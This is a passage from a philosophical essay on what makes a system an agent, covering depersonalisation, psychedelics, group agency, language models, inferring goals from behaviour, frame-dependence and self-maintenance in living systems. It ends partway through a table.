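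This does not prove that the groups feel equally in control. The study was conducted online with a non-clinical sample, and the groups differed in age and proportion of women. It also measured the sense of agency, not agency itself. But people who often felt detached from their own actions still worked at the task for half an hour and pressed the key when instructed.

Depersonalisation probably leaves most of the self-model in place. According to *I overthink—Therefore I am not*, people with the disorder may feel that another agent controls their thoughts or actions, but they know that the agent is themselves. *Recognizing Trauma-related Dissociation Behind Psychotic Phenomena* explains that the diagnosis requires them to recognise that such experiences are not objectively real.

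Meditation can have similar effects. Lindahl and Britton (2019), in *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here*, identified six kinds of change in the sense of self among Buddhist meditators, including the loss of ownership and of agency. One woman, whose account appears in Cheetah House's *Sense of Self Domain Summary*, felt that she was eight to ten inches to the right of her body and could not get back in. She still put her two young children to bed and kissed them, but felt no emotional connection to them. Her self-model put her in the wrong place, but it must have represented her arms and legs well enough for her to do this. She had not lost all felt valence, since she compared that year to being in hell.

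*Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* points out that a "selfless" state may lack only one aspect of self-consciousness. Someone can lose the sense of her life story but keep the sense of her body, or the reverse. A better test of the self-model would be a state in which all these aspects disappear at once.

The philosophers Chris Letheby and Raphaël Millière have argued that the psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT produces such states. In *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, Day and Zahavi (2026) analysed 411 written reports by users of the drug, 223 of which described some dissolution of the self. About 16% of the reports described losing track of one's place in space or time, 9% losing ownership or control of the body, and another 17% an extreme state in which almost nothing of the self remained. The writer Michael Pollan, for instance, reported that his "I" had exploded into confetti but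 that the terror continued.

Day and Zahavi doubt that even this state is completely without a self, because terror makes sense only if the experience matters to someone. They suggest that the person is still minimally self-conscious but no longer knows who he is. They may be right, but he would still lack a self-model in the sense of the definition. M has to guide choices, and a bare awareness that contains nothing about one's body, location or abilities could not guide any.

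So it would help to know what people in this state can do, but the reports are mostly about experience, and the drug disrupts perception and thought as well as the sense of self. In the extreme state, people seem to have no control over their thoughts or movements, which suggests that agency fades along with the self-model. But one person recalled trying to tell a companion how uneasy they felt, while unsure which of the two of them was "I". If that memory is accurate, it is an example of purposeful behaviour with a badly damaged self-model, though many users say they can't remember the experience properly.

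Researchers can remove parts more cleanly in a simulation. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026, *Active Inference*) altered the internal model of a simulated agent that looks for cheese in a T-shaped maze and may get a shock instead. They measured the agent's "empowerment", roughly how much its choice of action can affect what it expects to observe. If the model predicts the same observations whatever the agent does, the agent has zero empowerment and no basis for choosing left over right.

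An agent therefore needs to represent what its own actions would cause, but none of these cases shows that it needs a sense of self or a rich model of its body and values. If the first part of the definition requires only a representation of possible actions and their effects, it adds little to the third, because any system that compares its options in advance already has one.

### Agents made of other agents

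A corporation has no single body or brain, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. Their argument starts from a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. In one example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, she is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

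| | Was there a valid contract? | Did she break its terms? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict each other. If the judges vote only on whether the defendant is liable, she wins, although a majority accepts each of the two points that together would make her liable. If they vote on those two points and then apply the law, she loses, although two of the three judges think she should win.

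Other voting rules don't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining judgements on connected questions like these can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgements.
- It gives every member the same weight.
- It treats every question in the same way.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

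A group can avoid inconsistent judgements by treating some questions as premises and deriving its other judgements from the answers. It will then sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that we cannot treat such a group's attitudes as shorthand for what most of its members think.

An opponent can accept the proof and reply that only the judges act, because their votes, and a rule that people wrote and apply, completely determine the verdict. But a person's neurons may completely determine her decisions too, and she is still an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* likewise allows that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent.

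The dilemma concerns judgements, but majority voting can also fail to produce the valuation that the definition requires. Suppose three directors rank the options for a company. The first prefers expanding it, then leaving it alone, then selling it. The second prefers leaving it alone, then selling, then expanding, and the third prefers selling, then expanding, then leaving it alone. Two of the three prefer expanding to leaving it alone, two prefer leaving it alone to selling, and two prefer selling to expanding. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so no function V can represent them.

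Companies usually avoid such circles by giving someone the final say or by setting a target. A profit target is a plausible valuation, with a natural zero between profit and loss. It is less clear whether a loss is bad for the company itself or only for its shareholders and staff. One test would be to replace the managers with people who care about different things. The valuation seems to belong to the company if its accounts, rules and bonuses still lead the new managers to close a loss-making factory, and to the managers if the decision depends on who is in charge.

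Corporations meet the self-model condition surprisingly well. Their accounts, staff lists and forecasts represent the company itself, and managers use them to make decisions. These records can also misrepresent the company. If the books overstate its cash, for example, it may order machinery it can't pay for. However, it is people who read the books and place the order. Anyone who thinks that valence must be felt will deny that a company is an agent, unless they think it has feelings beyond those of its members.

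### Language models

Language models also raise the question of whose valuations their choices reflect. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility function to the answers. More capable models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

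Forced choices can produce a ranking even where a model has no real preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to surveys about values were unstable when the format changed. A utility function fitted to forced choices, like any utility function, also cannot show that anything is good or bad for the model.

Lindsey tested self-knowledge in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025) by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Hahami, Jain and Sinha, in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), got the same rate from a much smaller model, but that model's performance collapsed on closely related questions. Even accurate reports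 would not show that a model uses this knowledge when choosing what to do.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil required an agent's actions and goals to reflect what it had learned as an individual, and concluded that the language models of the time were not agents.

A prompt can make the same model play a kind assistant or a ruthless landlord, with different preferences. If all its preferences change with the role, the best candidate for the owner of the valuation is the network running with a particular prompt and history. The valuation doesn't belong to the trained network alone, which is the same in every role, or to the fictional landlord, who doesn't select any output. The model would have values beyond those of its characters if some of its preferences guided it in every role, just as an actor playing a villain will still help to evacuate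 the theatre in a fire.

### Verdicts

The table applies the formal definition to these cases and to the earlier ones.

| Case | Self-model | Valuation | Does behaviour follow it? | Verdict | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | None | None | No | Not an agent | An observer can invent a valuation that fits |
| Thermostat | None | Arguably the dial setting | No, because it predicts nothing | Not an agent | Turning the dial does change its behaviour |
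| Bacterium | Very thin at best | Uncertain | Only if its chemistry counts as prediction | Borderline | The line between reacting and predicting is unclear |
| Parkinson's tremor | The person has one | The person has one | No | A happening | The person's own body produces it |
| Unwilling addict | Yes | At least two, in conflict | Yes, the craving | Agent | The definition ignores which valuation should win |
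| Vulcan | Yes | Judged, not felt | Yes | Agent, if her judgements have a zero | Such a being may be impossible |
| Pure thinker | Perhaps | None | No | Not an agent | It may choose its thoughts |
| Person with athymhormia | Yes | At least in part | Seldom without prompting | Agent in few situations | The valuation itself may be damaged |
| Person with depersonalisation | Yes, without the usual feeling | Yes | Yes | Agent | The experiment did not use a clinical sample |
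| Person in extreme ego-dissolution | Almost none | Often terror or bliss | Apparently very little | Probably not an agent at the time | It relies on memories of a confused state |
| Corporation | Accounts and forecasts | Often a profit target | Yes, if the target outlasts the managers | Agent in some cases | People carry out every step |
| Language model | Some evidence, unreliable | A ranking without a clear zero | In part | Unsettled | Its preferences may change with its role |

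## Whether goals can be read from behaviour

Nobody can see a valuation from the outside, so we infer the goals of a dog, a colleague or a chess program mostly from their behaviour. But an observer who is free to choose the goal can find one that fits any behaviour.

### Goals that fit anything

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a system's reward function from its behaviour. A standard difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If a man walks into a lamp post, we could say that he wanted to, and explain the rest of his day in the same way, by giving a reward of 1 to each thing he does and 0 to everything else. An even simpler explanation gives everything a reward of 0. All actions then tie for best, so whatever the man does is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward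 functions that make a given policy optimal, and the zero function is always among them.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that treating something as an agent with a constant utility avoids false predictions only because it yields no informative ones. They reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for systems whose policy also differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around them. This excludes a thermostat that keeps the same rule whatever we connect it to. It doesn't exclude a constant utility, though, because a system whose policy changed for no reason would still maximise it.

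A zero reward fits the man's walk only because it fits every possible walk equally well. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, avoid this problem by letting the observer choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal. They prove that for any deterministic system, some combination of the two makes its actual behaviour the only optimal one. The observer can suppose that the system believes it will lose all chance of success as soon as it does anything else. The man then walks into the lamp post because he believes that any other step would end his chance of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such explanations are rarely if ever fruitful, but nothing the man does could refute this one.

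### Values and planners

People often fail to get what they want. Someone who keeps missing her train probably doesn't enjoy missing it, so to infer her values we also need to know how she turns values into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent this process as a planner p, which takes a reward function R and produces a policy, p(R). An observer sees only the policy π, and any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π is a possible explanation. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would not rule out any of these pairs.

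If a lizard always chooses to lie on a warm stone over a cold one, at least five explanations fit its behaviour.

| How the lizard chooses | Value of the warm stone | Value of the cold stone |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher value | +2 | −3 |
| Takes the lower value | −2 | +3 |
| Takes the warm stone whatever the values | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the higher value | +1 | 0 |
| Takes the lower value | −1 | 0 |

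We get the explanation with −2 and +3 from the one with +2 and −3 by reversing both the values and the way the lizard uses them. The same trick works for every planner. Define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

because the two minus signs cancel.

Offering the lizard gambles does not show whether it maximises or minimises value. Suppose it can choose between a mild stone worth 0 and a burrow that is equally likely to be warm or cold. If warmth is worth +2 and cold −3, the burrow is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, so a lizard that maximises value takes the mild stone. If the signs are reversed, the burrow is worth +0.5, and a lizard that minimises value also takes the mild stone.

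Behaviour alone therefore does not determine the sign of valence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not determine the zero point either, but it assumes that a system chooses what it prefers, so we could infer from the lizard's choice that the warm stone was better for it than the cold one. Without that assumption, we can't tell which stone is better for the lizard.

The obvious reply is that a lizard that reliably takes what it values least is a needlessly complicated idea. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument goes as follows:

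1. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) can compute the policy by applying p to R. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a pair that explains nothing. One such pair combines a reward of 0 with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs π. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever π does with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward.
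3. These empty pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that gave the correct explanation the code "0" and every other explanation an enormously long one. Penalising programs that take a long time to run is not enough to identify the correct explanation by its simplicity.

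Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would find sensible is more complex than the empty ones. One reason is that a sensible planner has to include people's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem of the sign would remain without it, because the minus signs cancel and add little complexity to an explanation.

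"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a machine could not learn what people want just by watching them. It would also need "normative assumptions" about values or rationality, which it could not deduce from behaviour. People agree fairly often about what others want, so they presumably share such assumptions. Biology might supply some of them. A lizard needs warmth to digest its food, which makes it more likely that it values warmth. But this works less well for people, who often have goals that evolution would not favour, as the use of contraception shows.

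The three-part definition makes its own normative assumption by requiring behaviour to tend towards higher predicted value. This rules out any explanation in which the lizard chooses the lower value or ignores values. In both remaining explanations the warm stone is better, but they differ in whether the cold stone is bad or neutral.

This definition still doesn't let us read values from behaviour, because it uses the system's own predictions. A mouse that runs away from cheese might dislike it, or might have a reversed sense of smell. As Levine points out, Richens and Everitt could recover an agent's world-model from its choices only because they assumed its utility was known. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the world-model and the utility from behaviour.

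### Four ways in which agency might depend on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the problem from goals to agency as a whole. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency into four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that we can't check any of these conditions without first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

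The boundary between an agent and its environment depends on a choice. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that when a person feels her way with a stick, the stick can count as part of her or as part of what she is exploring. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could enclose its entire neural network and random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Nan Jiang that important quantities, including the program's optimal policy, can change with the boundary.

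They introduce their claim about the source of action with the example of a wrecking ball knocking down a wall. The wall's fall originates in the ball and its operator, whereas a bird's flapping seems to originate in the bird. Kenton and colleagues' causal test can make this kind of distinction precise, but only after someone has chosen the variables. In some cases, the test detects an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another.

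A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues argue that we need a principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless, and that this principle comes from us.

They claim that a system that always gives the same output for the same input can be called adaptive in one sense but not in another. Its output changes with its input, but the rule relating the two never changes. They quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

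Abel and colleagues describe their argument as "purely philosophical". They do not define reference frames mathematically, and they leave a formal proof of their main claim to later work.

### Relative or arbitrary?

In several places they also say that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which is a much stronger claim. A property can depend on a frame without being up to the observer. For example, a passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. No one can make her speed relative to the train 60 km/h by preferring that answer. Observers can also convert one speed into the other, and those in both frames agree on how long she takes to reach the door.

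Agency has no such conversion rule so far, and nobody has shown what stays the same across all frames. But the four claims are too weak to show that nothing does. The claim about the source of action is only that two plausible choices sometimes give different answers, and the claim about adaptation covers only "many" systems. Perhaps a person is an agent in every plausible frame and a rock in none, and the choice of frame matters only for cases in between, such as thermostats.

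Frames appear to disagree partly because asking what a system's goal is leaves open where the system's boundary lies. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a common type of learning program made up of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will earn, and the actor chooses the action with the best prediction. If we draw the boundary around the actor, its goal is a high prediction. If we draw it around the critic, the goal is an accurate prediction. The two together pursue the reward itself, although neither does so alone. These descriptions are compatible because each boundary picks out a different system. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that their argument also rests on the other conditions. But the claim about adaptation has the same weakness, because once we have said what a system is supposed to adapt to, whether it adapts is no longer up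 to us.

The claim about goals is the hardest to answer. One way to choose between goals is by how well they help us predict the system. The rock's supposed goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock fails this test, as does the supposed desire of Dennett's lectern to stay where it is. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to select frames, but leave open which principles are defensible. Predictive power is good for ruling out silly goals, but how useful a prediction is depends partly on what the observer knows and can compute. It also can't determine the sign of valence, since the lizard that maximises R and the lizard that minimises −R behave identically.

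Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* yet, but several papers are relevant to it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that statements about agency are always relative to a description, and compares systems under the same description and time horizon. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) treats differences between observers as a reason to prefer theories of how a system initiates its own actions.

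*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) suggests a definition of agency without goals. A system would be an agent if and only if its environment can influence its outputs and its outputs can influence what it later observes. A working thermostat is then an agent, but the broken one is not, because nothing affects its output. This definition avoids having to choose a goal, though someone still has to decide where to draw the boundary between the thermostat and the room.

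### Comparing agents with devices

Another response is to accept that the observer makes choices and to write them down. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system. A device reacts to its inputs according to a fixed rule, with occasional errors, while an agent usually does what is best for some goal. If A is the average probability that the agent explanations give to the observed behaviour, and D is the average for the device explanations, then by Bayes's rule

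P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

This formula assumes that the observer starts out thinking that the two kinds of explanation are equally likely.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. That gives 24 possible situations with four moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent could have one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

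| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The indirect route is better evidence of agency than the direct one because it is longer and hard to reproduce with a simple rule. Random movement shows a limit of the method. Neither explanation fits it well, but the formula has no third option, so the device explanation gets a probability of 92%.

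In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns round and goes to a different one. If agents can change their goals, an agent is the better explanation by about 700 trillion to 1, but if they can't, a device is better by about a trillion to 1. The behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from what the observer assumes an agent can do. This is the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe, but here the assumption is explicit, so we can argue about it. People change their minds, so it seems reasonable to assume that agents can too.

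Other assumptions are harder to justify. If the observer considers every computable device, some of those devices contain a planning program and can imitate any agent, so the agent explanation can outscore the device explanation by only a limited margin. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for long computations. But if agents are not also penalised for planning, almost everything may then look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals to compensate.

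The problem of the sign also arises in their formula, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in advance. If a triangle can only move towards a balloon or away from it, ten moves in a row towards the balloon have a probability of 1/11 under the goal of reaching it, and so do ten moves in a row away from it. The formula treats the triangle that moves away as a balloon-seeker that gets every move wrong. Restricting the error rate to less than half would rule out this reading, but that restriction is itself an assumption about rationality.

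McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to approaches like this one. If every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, no feature of behaviour distinguishes agents from other systems. Orseau and colleagues can reply that they ask how well a limited set of goals explains what the system does, not whether such a combination exists. That seems right, although it makes the choice of the set more important.

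### The intentional stance in mathematical form

McGregor and colleagues aim instead to find all the ways an observer could consistently treat a system as an agent. They imagine an environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a signal of success, which the system may not be able to detect. An observer may attribute the corresponding goal and beliefs to the system if its behaviour maximises the chance of succeeding there at least once. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes, so it need not resemble the real one.

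They also ask how the attributed beliefs should change as the system receives new information. Suppose a machine has to deliver at least one parcel. Its first attempt has a 90% chance of success, but the machine gets no confirmation. Button A will deliver another parcel if the first arrived, but if it didn't, only button B will deliver one. The machine should press B, which guarantees at least one delivery, whereas pressing A leaves the chance at 90%.

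The machine should act as if its first attempt had failed, because its choice makes no difference otherwise. An observer might mistake this for a belief that the attempt probably failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can keep the beliefs it attributes to a system consistent as it updates them, by assuming at each step that success has not yet happened. They call this "value-laden filtering", and it shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals when behaviour is the only evidence. The result holds for systems with unlimited cognitive abilities and for some limited ones, but can fail for a system with too little memory.

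The framework deliberately allows the observer many interpretations, as does the regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues. The framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can remember and compute.

### What the mechanism adds

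Looking inside a system can remove some of these ambiguities. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. She loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens.

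Now suppose Alice is a program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs make the same move here for opposite reasons, and we can tell from the code which one we have.

This works only if the number labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, which the label doesn't guarantee. If we raise the number and Alice folds, she may want to lose, or the number may represent her chance of losing. To tell which, we would need to check whether the number goes up when she has the stronger hand. Access to the mechanism makes that check possible, because it lets us study what affects the number separately from how the number affects her behaviour.

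A robot lizard that stores a value for each stone is a harder case. If changing the stored values changes its choice, we can reject the explanation that it takes the warm stone whatever the values are. But one engineer might write the program to maximise a reward of +2 for warm and −3 for cold, and another to minimise a cost of −2 for warm and +3 for cold. Nobody would say that the second robot hates warmth because its number for warmth is negative. The sign is just notation, and in such a simple program there may be no further fact about whether it maximises R or minimises −R.

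A real difference can arise when a system uses its values in more than one place. Suppose a misplaced minus sign makes a chess program play the move that it scores lowest, so it loses every game. Another program might make the same moves because its designers built it to lose. In the faulty program, every part except the last step treats winning as good, including the part that learns from past games, so it makes sense to say that the program values winning but fails to win. The three-part definition supports this description less well, because the ranking that guides the program's moves favours losing, just as the one that guided Sam favoured the wine.

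Even if we could inspect the whole mechanism, we would have to decide which uses of a value determine its sign when they conflict, and which use fixes the zero. We would also have to decide where the system ends. The fault in the chess program could lie in a separate device that carries out its moves, and if that device is outside the system, the program chooses winning moves and the device spoils them. Some biologists argue that living things set their own boundaries. If so, an observer might not have to decide where those systems end.

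## Self-maintenance as a source of a system's own goals

A bacterium that can't find food dies, whether or not anyone is observing it. Some biologists and philosophers think that a system's own goals come from needs like this. On their view, a state is good for a system if it helps the system keep existing, and bad if it brings the system closer to breaking down. A driverless taxi gets its destination from its passenger, but a bacterium needs sugar because of how it works. The proposal would also determine whether a state's valence is positive or negative, because a lizard that needs warmth is better off on a warm stone whether it chooses by maximising value or by minimising it.

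### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues give a detailed version of this view. They call their three requirements for agency individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system sets itself apart from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form one "workplace" only because they are useful to the person who sits there. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent, by contrast, must define its own boundary. If every agent's boundary existed only because an observer drew it, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer to draw hers, and so on without end.

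The regress argument seems to show only that some agents must have boundaries that no observer drew, not that all agents do. For example, people might set their own boundaries and also draw the boundaries of robots.

A system can set its own boundary, as a living cell does. The cell's chemical reactions build a membrane, which keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis. Barandiaran and colleagues define a system without mentioning chemistry, as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and helps to keep at least one other going. Sunlight keeps a plant's leaves working, but the sun does not depend on the plant, so the sun belongs to the plant's environment. Each process must also tend to run down without the rest of the network.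 This makes the system precarious, because it lasts only as long as it keeps working.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues express this with three equations:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The equations for S and E are symmetrical because the change in each depends on both. The asymmetry comes from the last equation, in which the system's state changes p, a part of Q, for a limited time. For example, a diver standing on a cliff pushes down on the rock, and the rock pushes back. When her leg muscles contract, the conditions change from standing to free fall, and gravity pulls her down. A few metres inland, the same contraction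 would produce only a hop, so what she does depends on the whole of Q.

One weakness is that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a condition in Q or as an ordinary variable. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge this and would like a more principled account. So even if the system sets its own boundary, an observer may still have to make this choice, as Abel and colleagues would expect.

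Normativity means that the system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A cell can fail to keep its salt concentration within the range it needs, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The standard comes from precariousness, because the cell has to do certain things to continue existing. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that for metabolism, "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

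Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, only the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No, the flow is ordinary physics | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
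| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes, it keeps the kitten's temperature in range | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a system is an agent depends on the interaction. The kitten is not an agent when its mother pulls it closer, but it presumably is one when it crawls towards her. The formal definition therefore treats agency as relative to a particular coupling between a system and its environment. The kitten example also shows that a state can be good for a system even if the system did nothing to bring it about.

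The bacterium qualifies as an agent without much of a self-model. Barandiaran and colleagues note that it registers only whether the food concentration is rising or falling, and has no access to its own movement through space. So their account explains where a valuation might come from, but replaces the self-model in the three-part definition with self-production.

Survival determines which of two states is better for a system more clearly than it determines the zero of a valuation, the point where good ends and bad begins. Suppose a cell dies if its sugar level falls below 2 units. If the zero lies at the limit of survival, every state in which the cell is alive counts as good, even one in which it has 2.1 units and is running out. The direction of change is a better candidate for separating good from bad. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) describes adaptivity,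 by which a system regulates its interactions to avoid situations that would threaten its viability. A cell with this property responds to a falling sugar level before the level reaches 2. Falling would then be bad and rising good, but a cell stuck at 2.1 would be in a neutral state, the same problem that constant pain caused for prediction error.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn the connection between survival and meaning into a calculation. A system's state usually correlates with many things around it, but most of these correlations make no difference to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as the part that the system needs in order to go on existing. To find it, they proceed as follows:

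1. Take a large collection of systems in their surroundings, let them run for a chosen time, and measure their viability at the end.
2. Start again, but scramble the correlations between the systems and their surroundings.
3. Measure how much viability falls. This is the value of the information.
4. Repeat with partial scrambling, and find the least information that the systems can keep without any loss of viability. This is the amount of semantic information.

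They measure viability as negative entropy,

Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end. It is highest when the system is certain to be in one particular state. The reason for this choice is that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a living thing's atoms would be alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate puts the fraction at about 1 in 2 to the power of 46 million. If a system could be in almost any state, it is therefore almost certainly dead.

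Some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If we swapped these birds between forests, they could not find their stores and more of them would die within a year, so their information about where the food is has a high value. Swapping rocks between fields would hardly change how many crumble in a year. Hurricanes swapped between patches of warm sea would also be about as likely to last another hour as if they had stayed put, but this result depends on the surroundings we choose, because a hurricane moved over cold land would soon die out.

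Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate an agent that seeks food. The food is equally likely to be at any of five places in a row, and the agent starts at the middle one. It knows where the food is, moves towards it, and eats once the food is at most one place away. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy "death" state, which it has almost no chance of leaving.

Knowing which of five equally likely places holds the food takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But if the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it immediately, so it has no use for the difference between these places. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or within reach. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the semantic information is

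0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits.

About 60% of what the agent knows is therefore meaningful to it. If we scramble everything the agent knows, it heads for a random place. The food is at one of the ends two times in five, and the agent then fails to get close enough three times in five, so 24% of agents starve. Viability falls by about 22.1 bits, because a dead agent could be in any of a vast number of states. Each bit the agent knows is worth about 9.5 bits of viability.

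Information can also have a negative value. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if we scrambled what it senses, so by the standard of survival it is making a mistake. The value of information can therefore be positive, negative or zero, where zero means that the information makes no difference to survival. This doesn't give the bacterium's states a similar neutral point between good and bad, because negative entropy, like the logarithm of a probability, is never positive.

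Semantic information also leaves out much of what is good for a system, because it covers only what the system has to know. People die without oxygen, but they rarely need to know where it is, so scrambling their knowledge of the air around them would seldom harm them.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert try to avoid goals imposed from outside, but they admit that the scientist chooses the viability function. They answer that the same function applies to anything from a rock to a galaxy, whereas a utility function usually fits only one situation, and that a system almost always has to exist to achieve anything else. But negative entropy, the viability function they use, is a crude measure of existence. A person who turned into a rhinoceros would count as having survived, because both have low entropy. The scientist also chooses the boundary, the length of time and the starting conditions. Kolchinsky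 and Wolpert suggest choosing the ones that maximise semantic information, which might pick out agents automatically, but they leave this for later work.

### Flames and the renewal of constraints

A candle flame is a harder case than a rock. Its heat vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning gives off more heat. Each process needs another to continue, so a flame seems to meet the network requirement of Barandiaran and colleagues. Its hot gases also rise and draw in fresh air, which keeps it alight. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the flame does not regulate these processes. If the air runs short, the flame just burns lower, whereas a bacterium in worsening conditions changes how it swims.

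López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, give a different reason to exclude flames. Some parts of a system, which they call constraints, channel its faster processes, as a wick channels melted wax. A flame consumes its wick and cannot make another, but a cell builds and repairs the enzymes and membranes that channel its chemistry. Each constraint acts on one timescale, and the cell renews it on another. An enzyme, for example, can act in a fraction of a second, but the cell may take much longer to wear it out and replace it. These timescales must fit together for the processes to sustain each other in a loop, rather than form a chain that something outside the system has to start.

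López-Díaz and Gershenson separate agency from related properties by starting with a diagram of a cell that makes its own parts, senses its environment and responds to it. They then delete relations from the diagram and ask what the remaining system could do. Without sensing and response, for example, the cell still makes its own parts but can't adjust how it interacts with the environment. They distinguish four conditions this way.

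| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes and renews the constraints it needs to continue | A flame or a whirlpool |
| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states that keep it viable | A machine whose designer sets the goal |
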